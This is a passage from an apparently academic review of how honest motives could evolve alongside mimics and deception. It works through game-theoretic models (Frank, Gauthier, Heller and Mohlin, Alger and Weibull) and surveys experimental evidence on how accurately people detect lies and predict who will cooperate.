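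Once honest agents make up more than 80% of the population, an agent who trusts everyone averages more than 3 × 0.8, or 2.4, so inspection is no longer worthwhile and honest agents stop doing it. Mimics can then exploit nearly everyone they meet, so they average more than 4 and start to spread. When they pass 20% of the population, inspection becomes worthwhile again, which keeps the population close to four honest agents for every mimic. If inspection reduces an agent's payoff by 1.2, twice as much as before, the honest share falls to 60%. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* draws the same general conclusion from Frank's model, that defectors are more common where character is harder to check.

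The political scientist Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, finds a similar relationship among people who pass as members of another social category to get some benefit. The amount of mimicry and the effort others put into detecting it depend on each other. If judges could eliminate all mimics, they would soon have no reason to keep looking for them.

Judges and mimics also have different incentives. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* cites Frank's view that scrutiny should increase with the damage cheats do, and adds that manipulation should increase with the gains from successful cheating. In this game, as in McNally and Jackson's example, a successful mimic gains more than the deceived judge loses.

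This version of the model favors honest agents in one respect, because inspecting candidates lowers their payoff by the same total amount however rare honest partners are. If each candidate they inspected lowered it by 0.6, then in a population where one person in ten was honest, they would need about ten inspections to find a partner and would lose 6 to gain 3.

### How many mistakes a judge can afford

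The philosopher David Gauthier came to a similar conclusion by asking what it would be rational for a self-interested person to become. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the option that benefits them most. A constrained maximiser cooperates only with people who have the same disposition. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to become a constrained maximiser because that disposition brings the highest payoff one can realistically get from dealing with others who have it.

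The argument depends on how well people can judge one another's dispositions. Constrained maximisers would find each other and prosper if everyone were transparent, but could not tell whom to cooperate with if everyone were opaque. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

The same payoffs can illustrate how translucent agents need to be. Pairs form at random, and a share *s* of the population is honest. Honest agents always recognise one another, but they mistake mimics for honest agents at rate *m*. They cooperate with anyone who looks honest and defect against any mimic they recognise. Mimics always defect.

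An honest agent gets 3 from another honest agent. From a mimic it gets 0 if it takes the mimic for honest, and 1 if it does not. Its average payoff is

3*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)

A mimic gets 5 from an honest agent that accepts it and 1 from everyone else. Its average payoff is

1 + 4*sm*

Honest agents do at least as well as mimics when the first payoff is no smaller than the second. This simplifies to 2*s* ≥ *m*(1 + 3*s*), or

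*m* ≤ 2*s*/(1 + 3*s*)

This is also what Gauthier's condition for translucent agents comes to with these payoffs, if constrained maximisers never fail to recognise each other.

| Honest share of the population | Highest *m* at which honesty holds its own |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 0.50 |
| One half | 0.40 |
| One tenth | 0.15 |
| One hundredth | 0.02 |

Honesty can survive in a population where nearly everyone is honest, even if judges accept almost half of the mimics they meet. But good judges are not enough when honest agents are rare, because honest agents then seldom meet each other. With *m* at 0.3, honest agents spread only if they already make up at least 27% of the population, and below that they die out. A few honest relatives could reach that share in a small band, but not if they were scattered through a large population.

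The formula includes the judges' error rate but no term for anyone's intelligence. This counts in favour of the error-rate claim and against the parity claim that caring could evolve only where judge and judged were equally clever. Equal ability would still matter if it helped to keep *m* low, but it has no other role in the formula.

The limit also depends on the payoffs. If betraying a cooperator brought 9 instead of 5, the limit in a mostly honest population would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If honest agents recognise each other only 80% of the time, and both defect when they fail, every limit in the table falls by a fifth. Judges therefore can't solve the problem just by becoming more suspicious, since a judge who rejects everybody avoids deception but also never cooperates. These limits are hard to meet for judges who see a stranger only once, given that people in experiments catch strangers'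 lies only slightly more often than chance.

### Judging people by what they do

Judges with time can watch how someone behaves. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built simulated agents that infer what others value from their choices. Their main agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values its own payoff plus a fraction of its partner's. That fraction is its current estimate of the probability that the partner shares its values.

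Suppose Bob can give up 1 so that Alice gets 3. If he thinks there is an even chance that Alice is a reciprocator, he values her gain at 1.5, which is more than the 1 he would lose, so he gives. If Alice then keeps everything when her turn comes, Bob lowers his estimate of the chance that she is a reciprocator, because a selfish person would keep everything but a reciprocator would do so only by mistake. His estimate falls well below the one-third he needs to keep giving, so he stops.

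A refusal can mean different things depending on what happened before it. If Bob had first kept everything for himself, Alice might be a reciprocator who refused because he seemed selfish. To interpret her refusal, Bob has to consider what she believes about him. Agents who couldn't do this would confuse justified refusals with selfish ones and punish the wrong people.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mixed reciprocators with selfish agents and unconditional altruists in populations of ten. The costs and benefits changed with every decision, so no agent could rely on a fixed rule for one particular game. Agents made a random choice by mistake 2.5% of the time. When each pair interacted only once or twice, selfish agents did best. With three or more interactions, reciprocators became the most common type. With nine interactions per pair, they stayed the most common until mistakes affected about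 30% of decisions.

Reciprocators also did well when no pair met twice, as long as enough other agents were watching. But selfish agents took over once observers misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions. Observers then came to different conclusions about the same agent, while each assumed that everyone else had seen the same thing.

These simulations add two things to Frank's account. First, a judge's error rate can fall as evidence accumulates. An honest-looking face affects only the judge's first guess, and a few selfish acts are enough to correct it. Second, the evidence is the behaviour itself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, since a fake would have to help whenever a reciprocator would.

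That argument is convincing for the selfish agents in the simulations, which consider only the current decision and so reveal themselves almost at once. But a person who expected a valuable opportunity next year could help in small matters until then and build the same record as a reciprocator. A record of behaviour is good evidence of how someone acts when the stakes are ordinary, but weaker evidence of what they would do for a much larger prize.

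The simulations also show why a judge's ability might still matter. A judge who reads motives from behaviour needs to know what a selfish person, an altruist and a reciprocator would each do in the same situation and what each would believe about the others, whereas a judge who watches for a blush needs to know much less. How much equal ability matters may therefore depend on the kind of evidence judges use.

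### Could mimics evolve the same signs?

The main objection to Frank's model is that mimics should evolve the signs of honesty too. It comes from biology, where W. D. Hamilton in 1964 imagined a gene that gave its carriers a visible mark, enabled them to recognise the mark in others and made them help whoever had it. Richard Dawkins later pictured the mark as a green beard. But a mutant could have the beard without helping others. Such mutants, which biologists call falsebeards, would receive help without giving any and would spread until no helpers were left.

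Koliofotis finds that this objection applies to Frank's 1987 model, which includes cooperators with one set of signs and defectors with another, but no defectors with the cooperators' signs. When such defectors are added, they drive cooperation to extinction, so Frank's result depends on leaving them out.

Frank replied that an emotional expression is a complex pattern across the face, voice and body, so a defector who lacked the emotion would be unlikely to acquire the whole pattern by mutation. This does not address a mimic who starts out with the emotion. The philosophers Joseph Heath and Catherine Rioux argued in 2018 that a falsebeard could easily arise among cooperators by losing only the tendency to help. Koliofotis answers that the emotion causes both the help and the sign. If sympathy makes people help and also softens their faces, a mutation that weakens sympathy will change both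 their behaviour and their faces. He calls this a "red-beard" explanation, to distinguish it from one in which the sign and the behaviour happen to be inherited together.

This works if every change in helping goes through the emotion, but other motives also affect whether people help. Someone may feel and plainly show real sympathy for a beggar but still keep their money because they want it more. If a mutation made people greedier without making them less sympathetic, they would look just as kind but help less. Koliofotis considers a related possibility, that the brain might produce the sign and the help through separate mechanisms. He replies that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms, so the two would probably share parts, and changing one would often change the other. That would make it harder for falsebeards to evolve, but not impossible.

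Frank's conclusion doesn't require ruling out mimics, and Koliofotis himself notes that the signs of cooperators and defectors need to differ only on average. With the payoffs used above, honest agents in a mostly honest population can do at least as well as mimics if mimics pass as honest less than half the time. But the calculation treats the mimics' success rate as fixed. If mimics kept improving, the rate could rise past that limit in a population where honesty had been secure for generations. Whether they would keep improving depends on how the benefit of each improvement compares with the effort it takes.

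## How motives evolve when the ability to deceive evolves too

In the calculations based on Frank's and Gauthier's work, mimics passed as honest at a fixed rate. But that rate depends on how clever the mimics and their judges are, which also evolves. Economists who study the origins of preferences have built models in which motives and the ability to hide them evolve together.

### How unselfish preferences can pay

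The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. In this approach, each agent inherits preferences and chooses whatever move they favour. Its material payoff, such as the food it gets, then determines how many offspring or imitators it has. *On the Evolution of Preferences* (Gamba, 2011) describes this as a process with two speeds. Behaviour settles quickly, before the mix of preferences in the population changes. The mix then shifts slowly as agents with higher material payoffs leave more successors.

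Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions, some other preference does better than wanting only material payoffs, if partners can see that preference. This is true even though evolution rewards material payoffs. An agent's preferences affect its payoff through its own choices and through how others respond to those preferences. A slight departure from selfishness moves the agent only slightly away from its best choice, which barely lowers its payoff, while the resulting change in its partner's behaviour can raise it by much more.

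Suppose two partners each decide how hard to work. Each one's payoff is their own effort multiplied by one plus the other's effort, minus the square of their own effort. Two selfish partners will both work at a level of 1 and get 1 each. Suppose instead that one of them gives the other's payoff a weight of 0.2. If the selfish partner doesn't notice and keeps working at 1, the caring partner works at 1.1 and gets 0.99, a loss of 0.01. If the selfish partner sees the motive and both adjust, the caring partner works at about 1.14 and gets 1.06, while the selfish partner works at about 1.07 and gets 1.15. But when caring agents are rare, most selfish agents meet each other and get only 1, so caring agents whose motive is visible will spread.

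The result does not favour kindness in particular. In other games, the preference that pays might be spite or overconfidence.

### Visible and hidden preferences

Observability is the probability that one player sees what the other really wants. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studied how it affects the outcome when agents meet in random pairs. If players always see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual cooperation. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could raise their material payoff by changing only their own move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

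To see why visible preferences lead to efficiency, suppose everyone defects under the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for betraying a cooperator and 0 for being betrayed). A few newcomers arrive who cooperate with one another and defect against everyone else. Like everyone else, they get 1 from the residents, but they get 3 from each other, so they spread. The economist Arthur Robson called this a "secret handshake" in 1990. It can't work if preferences are invisible, because agents can't treat one kind of partner differently from another. Everyone then faces the same behaviour from others, and those who maximise their material payoff do at least as well as the rest.

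Between these extremes, the handshake can work even if players seldom recognise each other. Suppose each player sees the partner's preferences with probability *p*, and newcomers cooperate only when they see that the partner is another newcomer. With these payoffs, newcomers average 1 + 3*p* − *p*² with each other. If *p* is only 0.1, they average 1.29, still more than the 1 that everyone else gets.

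These glimpses are rare but perfectly clear. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if players instead get an almost uninformative signal about their partner, mutual defection stays stable however often they get it. A clear view of one partner in ten may therefore do more for cooperation than a faint impression of all of them. This is a problem for Frank's commitment model if blushes and tones of voice give only faint impressions.

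### Samuelson's objection

These models assume that preferences are visible without explaining why they would be. *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics* (Samuelson, 2004) argues that in any population whose preferences differ from material self-interest, an agent would do best by imitating the usual preferences "while actually having material preferences". Samuelson calls such agents hybrids, and this report calls them mimics. He writes that "all bets are off" once a model lets preferences and the signals of preferences evolve separately, which it must do to show whether mimics would take over.

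This is the economists' version of the falsebeard problem in biology. Samuelson had already said in 2001, in a passage Gamba quotes, that the approach could meet the challenge only if the model explained observability. Ten years later, he and Robson concluded that without observable preferences the approach "leads to no new results".

### Heller and Mohlin's model

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Each agent's type in their model consists of its preferences, which can rank the outcomes of the game in any order, and its cognitive level *n*, a positive whole number.

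Being at level *n* lowers an agent's fitness by *k*(*n*), which is zero at level 1 and rises without limit. Heller and Mohlin say higher levels reduce fitness because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and because an agent who spends time learning to manipulate others has less time to learn other useful skills.

Agents meet in random pairs. A cleverer agent, with level *n*, deceives one with a lower level *n*′ with probability *q*(*n*, *n*′). Nobody can deceive an equal or someone cleverer. An agent's level therefore measures its ability both to lie and to detect lies, which amounts to assuming that the best liars are also the hardest to fool.

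A successful deceiver sees what the victim wants and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then makes the best move according to its own preferences and this false belief. The only moves the deceiver cannot induce are those the victim would reject whatever it believed. Victims never become suspicious, no matter how common false promises are. Heller and Mohlin defend this assumption on the grounds that each deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears the same one often enough to learn that it is false.

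If the deception fails, or if the two agents are equals, each sees the other's preferences perfectly. They then play a Nash equilibrium based on those preferences, so neither would prefer a different move given what the other is doing. Before it moves, the cleverer agent knows whether its deception has worked.

One of the journal's referees pointed out that the same mathematics could describe social rank, with *q* as the probability that the higher-ranking agent wins a struggle and dictates what the other does. The model therefore covers both being outwitted and being overpowered, although the two are very different for the question of human judges.

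A population is stable if all its types do equally well and no small group of newcomers, whatever their preferences and levels, can do better than the residents.

### When cooperation survives

The main result compares two quantities. One is the deviation gain, *g*, the most that a player can gain by betraying others who all follow the cooperative convention. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 instead of 3, so *g* is 2. The other is the effective cost of deception, *c*, the lowest available ratio of the cost of extra ability to the chance that it deceives an ordinary opponent:

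*c* = the minimum of *k*(*n*)/*q*(*n*, 1) over all levels *n* ≥ 2

The result applies to games with a punishment action, a move that keeps the partner below the efficient payoff whatever the partner does. Defection is such a move here, because someone facing a defector gets at most 1. Heller and Mohlin prove that in these games an efficient convention can be stable if and only if *g* ≤ *c*. If no two outcomes have equal payoffs, only an efficient convention can be stable.

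Suppose everyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma is at level 1, cooperates and gets 3. A newcomer at level 2 gets 5 by defecting when it deceives its partner, and 3 by cooperating when it fails. Its average payoff is 3 + 2*q* − *k*, which is higher than the residents' 3 only if *k*/*q* is below 2.

| *k* | *q* | *k*/*q* | Newcomer's average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 2.9 | Cooperation holds |
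| 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 3.4 | Deceivers invade |

The table assumes that no higher level has a better ratio than level 2, since otherwise *c* would be lower. The proofs also require at least three possible moves, so one can add a move that leaves a player worse off than either cooperating or defecting, whatever the partner does. Nobody uses this move, and the results stay the same.

This model's assumptions are less favourable to cooperators than those of the earlier calculation based on Gauthier's work. In that calculation, a mimic who fooled a quarter of its honest partners averaged only 2, because the rest recognised it and defected. A deceiver in this model can still cooperate and get 3 when its trick fails, so it loses nothing by failing. Even a trick that rarely works is worthwhile if the burden of the extra ability is small enough. If exposed deceivers got only 1, those in the second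 row of the table would average 2.4 and could not invade.

### Equal ability as a result of cooperation

In this model's stable states, everyone is at level 1. If all agents cooperate with everyone they meet, extra ability lowers an agent's fitness and brings no benefit. Equal ability is therefore a result of stable cooperation in this model, whereas the parity claim treats it as a precondition for caring.

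Cooperation remains stable when becoming better at deception lowers an agent's fitness enough relative to how often the deception works. Suppose that a cleverer agent could deceive ordinary partners nine times out of ten, but that the extra ability lowered its fitness by 2. The ratio of fitness loss to success rate would be about 2.2, and cooperation would hold even though ordinary agents would be poor judges of anyone so clever. If the extra ability worked only one time in twenty but lowered fitness by just 0.05, the ratio would be 1 and deceivers would invade. The error-rate claim is therefore incomplete too. Better judges help by reducing *q*, but how low their error rate has to be depends on how much fitness the mimics lost by becoming cleverer.

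People are obviously not at the lowest possible level of cleverness. Heller and Mohlin conclude that the kind of arms race Humphrey described happens outside equilibrium or in special games, such as contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where a win brings 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose that being at level 2 lowers fitness by 1 but lets a player always outwit level 1, and that being at level 3 lowers fitness by more than 2. A population where almost everyone is at level 2 can then be stable. Its members mostly play against others at level 2 and win as often as they lose, so their extra ability gains them almost nothing. They would all be better off if nobody had it. Since people play many games, contests like this might maintain a level of cleverness that cooperation alone would not.

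A variant of the model allows all agents to share a higher level of ability. Their preferences can depend on the partner's type as well as on the moves, so they can cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else. The ratio that matters is now the extra burden of going beyond the common level, divided by the chance of deceiving someone at that level. Suppose that the common level lowers everyone's fitness by 1.5, and that the best available step up lowers it by a further 0.5 and lets an agent deceive one partner in five. The ratio is 2.5, which is too high for an agent to benefit from getting ahead. A simpler newcomer wouldn't benefit either. It would avoid the burden of 1.5, but the residents would defect against it, leaving it with at most 1, while they get 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

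This is closer to the human case, because everyone is equally clever and cleverer than cooperation requires. But it depends on agents refusing to cooperate with anyone unlike themselves, including less clever agents who couldn't deceive them.

The same preferences can also let agents of different cognitive ability coexist. Heller and Mohlin show this with the Hawk-Dove game, in which two doves get 1 each and two hawks get nothing. Suppose that a hawk who meets a dove gets 2 and leaves the dove with 0.5. Suppose also that level 2 lowers fitness by 0.75 and always deceives level 1, and that level 3 lowers fitness by 1.6. The population can then settle with half its members at level 1 and half at level 2. Agents play dove with their equals, while those at level 2 exploit those at level 1. Average fitness is 0.75 at both levels, because level 2 agents gain just enough from exploitation to offset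 the fitness they lose to their greater ability. They cooperate with each other as much as level 1 agents do, so their behaviour among themselves does not show how they treat level 1 agents.

### What the cooperators want

To prove that a convention can be stable, Heller and Mohlin need only one example of preferences that would maintain it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with the preferences they use values outcomes as follows:

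| Agent's move | Partner cooperates | Partner does anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |
| The added third move | −1 | −1 |

This agent is indifferent between cooperating with a cooperator and betraying one, and cooperates because that is the convention. It enjoys only defecting against a partner who breaks the rule. Nothing in the table depends on how well the partner does, so these preferences are closer to rule-following with a taste for punishment than to affection. Other preferences might also work, and Heller and Mohlin don't predict which kind would evolve.

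Simple caring would not work in this game because, as shown earlier, anyone who cares enough to cooperate with a cooperator will also cooperate with a defector. An open defector would get 5 from every member of a population of such agents, even though they could all see exactly what it wanted. Caring could survive if it came with something like the moralistic anger at cheats that Trivers described, or if agents cared only about certain partners.

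### If equals cannot read each other

Heller and Mohlin stress that their results depend on equally capable players seeing each other's preferences. In an extension, they let each player see the partner's preferences only with probability *p* when there is no deception. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then unstable whenever *p* is below 1, however high the effective cost of deception.

The preferences in the table help explain why. If agents instead strictly preferred cooperating with a cooperator to betraying one, they would also tolerate a partner who defected very rarely. A newcomer who did so would gain slightly from everyone and spread. To prevent this, agents need preferences like those in the table, which make them defect against anyone who is even slightly unreliable. This works as long as they can see who is unreliable. But an agent who can't see its partner's preferences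 knows only that a few people in the population sometimes defect, and that any partner might be one of them. It therefore defects against everybody, and cooperation collapses.

Mutual defection is not stable either, because agents who sometimes recognise their own kind can still use the secret handshake. The population therefore has no stable state when *p* is between 0 and 1, but cooperation can still occur. For the related case where *g* is greater than *c*, Heller and Mohlin suggest that the population might cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and periods when agents of different levels coexist and cooperation is patchy.

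Their model therefore only partly answers Samuelson's objection. It explains why agents might not become clever enough to hide their preferences, but it still assumes that agents who are not deceiving anyone are completely transparent. That assumption is unrealistic, because even ordinary people can keep their feelings from showing.

### Preferences that spread unseen

Other models show how unselfish preferences could spread even if no one can see them. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) drop the assumption that agents meet at random. People often deal with relatives, neighbours and members of their own religion, so someone with a preference may be more likely than someone without it to meet a partner who has it. The difference between these two probabilities, when the preference is rare, is the index of assortativity. It is 0 if pairs form at random and 1 if agents meet only their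 own kind. Samuelson calculates that it is 1/2 for full siblings in a simple model of inheritance.

Alger and Weibull prove that under fairly general conditions evolution favours a type they call *homo moralis*, which maximises a mixture of two things:

(1 − *κ*) × (its actual payoff) + *κ* × (the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice)

The weight *κ* is the agent's degree of morality, and its stable value equals the index of assortativity. With random pairing, the stable *κ* is 0 and the agent is selfish. This is because agents with a new preference sometimes meet each other and so experience the effects of their own behaviour. Rare defectors, for example, betray many cooperators but lose when they meet one another.

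If agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here can cooperate with any probability, *homo moralis* never cooperates when the index is 1/4 or less. It cooperates two-thirds of the time when the index is 1/2, as for siblings, and always cooperates when the index is 2/3 or more.

This supports part of the no-judge claim, since nobody in the model evaluates anyone. But *homo moralis* acts on a principle like Kant's, asking what would happen if everyone behaved the same way, and gives no direct weight to its partner's welfare. When the index is 2/3 or more, it behaves exactly like a caring agent, so its behaviour would not reveal its motive. The model also explains little about dealings between strangers who meet more or less at random, where the index is close to zero.

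Gamba shows that altruism can spread unseen if selfish agents have false beliefs that their own behaviour prevents them from correcting. In her example, two players take turns to stop a game or continue it:

| Where the game ends | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Second player stops | 0 | 2 |
| First player stops on the second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

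Altruists want the largest total, so they always continue. Selfish players believe that others rarely continue, so they stop at the first opportunity and never discover how often they are wrong. If each player is equally likely to move first or second, altruists' average payoff is three times their share of the population, while selfish players' is 0.5 plus that share. Altruists therefore do better once they make up more than a quarter of the population.

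This protection lasts only while selfish players don't know what to expect. In a population of almost all altruists, who average 3, a selfish newcomer who did know would average 3.5. When it moved first, it would continue at first and then stop just before the end. When it moved second, it would let the game continue. People who gossip and watch one another would probably not stay ignorant for long.

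### Choosing partners without seeing their motives

Agents in these models do not choose their partners, but in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) they do. A set of partnerships in this model is stable if no two agents would both rather leave their current partners for each other. Partners can also agree on how to play, for instance by tossing a coin to decide who gets the better role, but only if each would keep to the agreement voluntarily.

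Purely selfish agents can do badly under these conditions, and so can agents who care only about the total payoff. In one game that Wang and Wu use, partners who take different roles get 8 and 2. Two selfish agents both insist on the better role and get 3 each. Agents who care only about the total could toss a coin for the roles and average 5, but they are equally content to take 2 every time while a partner takes 8, so others can exploit them.

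If agents can see each other's types, two kinds of preference do at least as well as any competitor. Agents with the first kind, which Wang and Wu call "morally constrained selfish", insist on an efficient outcome and, among efficient outcomes, want the largest share for themselves. If they do badly, they can find each other and agree to split the proceeds evenly. Agents with the second kind, "parochial efficient", care only about dealings with their own type, where they value their partner's payoff as much as their own.

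When types are hidden, only the parochial efficient agents are sure to keep their advantage. Suppose an agent in a bad partnership can propose a new one to someone who may or may not share its type. A morally constrained selfish agent may stay where it is, because an impostor could accept, behave badly and leave it worse off than before. A parochial efficient agent puts no value on dealings with other types, so the risk of an impostor doesn't deter it, and it makes the proposal for the chance of finding a partner like itself. In every stable outcome, parochial efficient agents end up in partnerships that play efficiently, and they get at least as much on average as any other type.

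Among the preferences in these models that survive without observation, this one comes closest to caring, because these agents want their partners to do well and are not just following a rule. Wang and Wu note that this concern could be read as altruism or as an impartial wish for the largest total payoff. Either way, agents extend it only to others of their own type.

Samuelson's objection still partly applies to the model. Its agents can see public labels on potential partners and know how common each type is among people with a given label. The labels are part of the stable outcome, so the model does not show how they became informative. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent will not keep an agreement to cooperate, so a stable outcome requires labels that separate selfish agents from parochial efficient ones. Before such labels exist, mimics could still accept the same proposals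 and betray the people who made them.

Wang and Wu suggest informally how the labels might develop. If everyone can see who changes partners and how the new partners then treat each other, people can gradually learn each person's type. Partner choice therefore still needs judges, but they can rely on behavior without having to read minds.

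## How accurately people detect lies and selfish intentions

Honest motives can spread only if judges don't mistake mimics for caring agents too often. Psychologists have mostly studied how often real people make this mistake by asking volunteers to judge whether strangers are lying. Fewer experiments ask people to predict who will betray a partner.

### Catching lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, some people lie or tell the truth on instruction, and others judge which they did. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of such experiments, covering 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They believed 61% of the truths but caught 47% of the lies.

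The results vary little from study to study. No group of judges averaged more than 73% accuracy, and the few high scores came from small samples, where chance has the most effect. Police officers, psychiatrists, auditors and others who deal with lies at work were no more accurate than other people judging the same statements.

Judges were least accurate with silent video, getting 50.5% right, compared with 53% from sound alone and 54% from video with sound. Even a written transcript was more useful than silent video. This fits poorly with Frank's theory, in which faces and posture help to reveal character. Bond and DePaulo think that people expect liars to look tormented, while most liars find their own lies easy to justify and feel little guilt. But these experiments tested only whether judges could detect lies, and sympathy might still show in ways that a mimic would find hard to copy.

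*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig, 2011) describes two explanations for the poor results. Judges may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few signs to find. People do have mistaken ideas about lying, such as the belief, found all over the world, that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018). But the second explanation probably matters more. When researchers pooled the evidence on 158 possible signs of lying, most had no connection with lying and the rest were generally weak, so even a judge who knew all the right signs would often be wrong.

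The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people accept statements without considering whether they are true, and start to doubt only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a warning from someone else. This works well if most people are honest most of the time. If 95% of statements are true, someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time, compared with about 61% for someone who scrutinises each statement as accurately as the judges in these experiments.

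The same habit of believing others makes it easy for the few who do lie to go undetected. Experiments force judges to consider whether each speaker is lying, which people rarely do in ordinary conversation. Bond and DePaulo therefore suspect that people are even more trusting outside the laboratory. If so, they probably miss more lies there too.

### How the figures compare with the limit for honesty

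The earlier calculation based on Gauthier's work gave a limit of 0.5 on the false-acceptance rate, *m*, in a population where nearly everyone is honest. If we treat liars as mimics, judges who catch 47% of lies have an *m* of 0.53, just over the limit.

That limit assumed that honest agents always recognise one another, but judges in these experiments disbelieved 39% of truths. If two honest agents recognise each other only 61% of the time and otherwise both defect, the limit falls to about 0.31. With the payoffs used earlier, honest agents would average 2.22 and a rare mimic 3.12. To keep mimics from doing better, judges would need to accept honest agents at least twice as often as mimics, but these judges believed truths only about 1.15 times as often as lies.

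Judges this poor could keep mimics out only if betraying a cooperator brought little more than cooperating did, a payoff of at most about 3.3 compared with 3.

However, missing a lie is only roughly comparable to accepting a mimic as a partner. The liars in most experiments were ordinary people following instructions, and a judge who believes one false statement from a stranger may still refuse to hunt with that person. Experiments on cooperation more closely resemble the decision to accept a partner.

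### Predicting who will cooperate

In 1993 Frank tested his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. They had 99 strangers talk in groups of three for 30 minutes. The participants knew they would then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two, and they could make promises, though nobody could enforce them. Each also predicted what the other two would do, and these predictions were better than chance.

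Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five later ones, including three of their own. Participants talked for between 10 and 30 minutes in groups of two to four. Overall, the odds that someone predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who went on to cooperate as for one who defected (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). The results varied a lot between experiments, and in one of them participants showed no ability to predict cooperation.

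People tell cooperators from defectors better than they tell truths from lies, with an odds ratio of 2.19 compared with 1.46, but they still make many mistakes. At 2.19, someone who trusts 80% of cooperators will also trust about 65% of defectors. To accept cooperators twice as often as defectors, a judge this skilled would have to turn away about five out of every six cooperators. Someone with many possible partners might be able to do that, but most people would lose too many good partners.

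Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three without knowing that a game would follow. For each of the other two, each student then chose whether to keep $3 or give it to that person, who would receive double. Students gave the money away in 66% of these decisions. When they guessed how the others had treated them, they were right 109 times out of 206, compared with about 108 expected by chance.

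The students seem to have based their guesses mainly on their own behaviour. In 87% of cases they guessed that a partner had treated them the same way they had treated the partner. After allowing for this, Manson and colleagues found that students expected *more* cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire measuring callousness and manipulation. These partners are the closest thing to mimics in the experiment.

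The two kinds of experiment may have produced different results because only the first kind told people about the game in advance. Knowing about it gave defectors a reason to pretend, but it also gave judges a reason to pay attention and let everyone discuss what they would do. Manson and colleagues point out that judges then have to spot false promises. Choosing a hunting partner is more like this, since both people know what they are agreeing to do, while the small-talk experiment is closer to forming an impression of someone who might later become a partner.

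Television game shows provide much larger stakes. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, showed people a programme in which contestants played a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. Viewers estimated the chance that each contestant would cooperate, and their estimates averaged only 7 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors. Viewers did better when the host asked contestants directly what they intended to do, because the viewers could somewhat distinguish true answers from false ones.

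The contestants themselves may not do much better. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied the British show *Golden Balls*, where the prize averaged more than $20,000, and found little sign that contestants were more likely to cooperate with opponents who could be expected to cooperate. Contestants may have been unable to tell who would cooperate, or they may have been able to tell but didn't let it affect their choice.

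Experiments with photographs and short silent videos have given mixed results. Sparks and colleagues cite nine studies in which facial features or expressions helped predict cooperation or honesty. In one of them, from 2007, Jan Verplaetse and colleagues found that people could identify defectors from photographs taken at the moment of decision, but not from neutral portraits. So a face may sometimes show what a person is about to do without revealing much about their character. Other experiments with images have found little or no accuracy. Sparks and colleagues also note that many of the people pictured had no reason to look cooperative, so even the positive results don't show that judges can detect deliberate deception.

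### Knowing what to check

People look much more capable in experiments on reasoning about cheating. These experiments use the Wason selection task, in which each of four cards has one fact about a person on the front and another on the back. Subjects choose which cards to turn over to find out whether anyone breaks a rule, such as "if a person is a biologist, then that person enjoys camping". The correct cards are the ones showing "biologist" and "dislikes camping", because only these could reveal someone who breaks the rule. Only 5 to 30% of people choose correctly with rules of this kind.

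*Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010) reports that 65 to 80% of subjects choose correctly when the rule describes an exchange and breaking it means cheating. This holds even for unfamiliar exchanges, such as "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root". When the rule is worded in this order, strict logic requires checking people who have a tattoo and people who got no root. Subjects instead tend to check people who took the root and people who have no tattoo, which catches anyone who took the benefit without earning it. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, show the same pattern as people in industrial societies.

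Cosmides and colleagues conclude that humans evolved a specialised ability to look for cheats. Their critics, including the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Jerry Fodor, think that people reason well about permissions and duties in general, and that social exchange is just one example.

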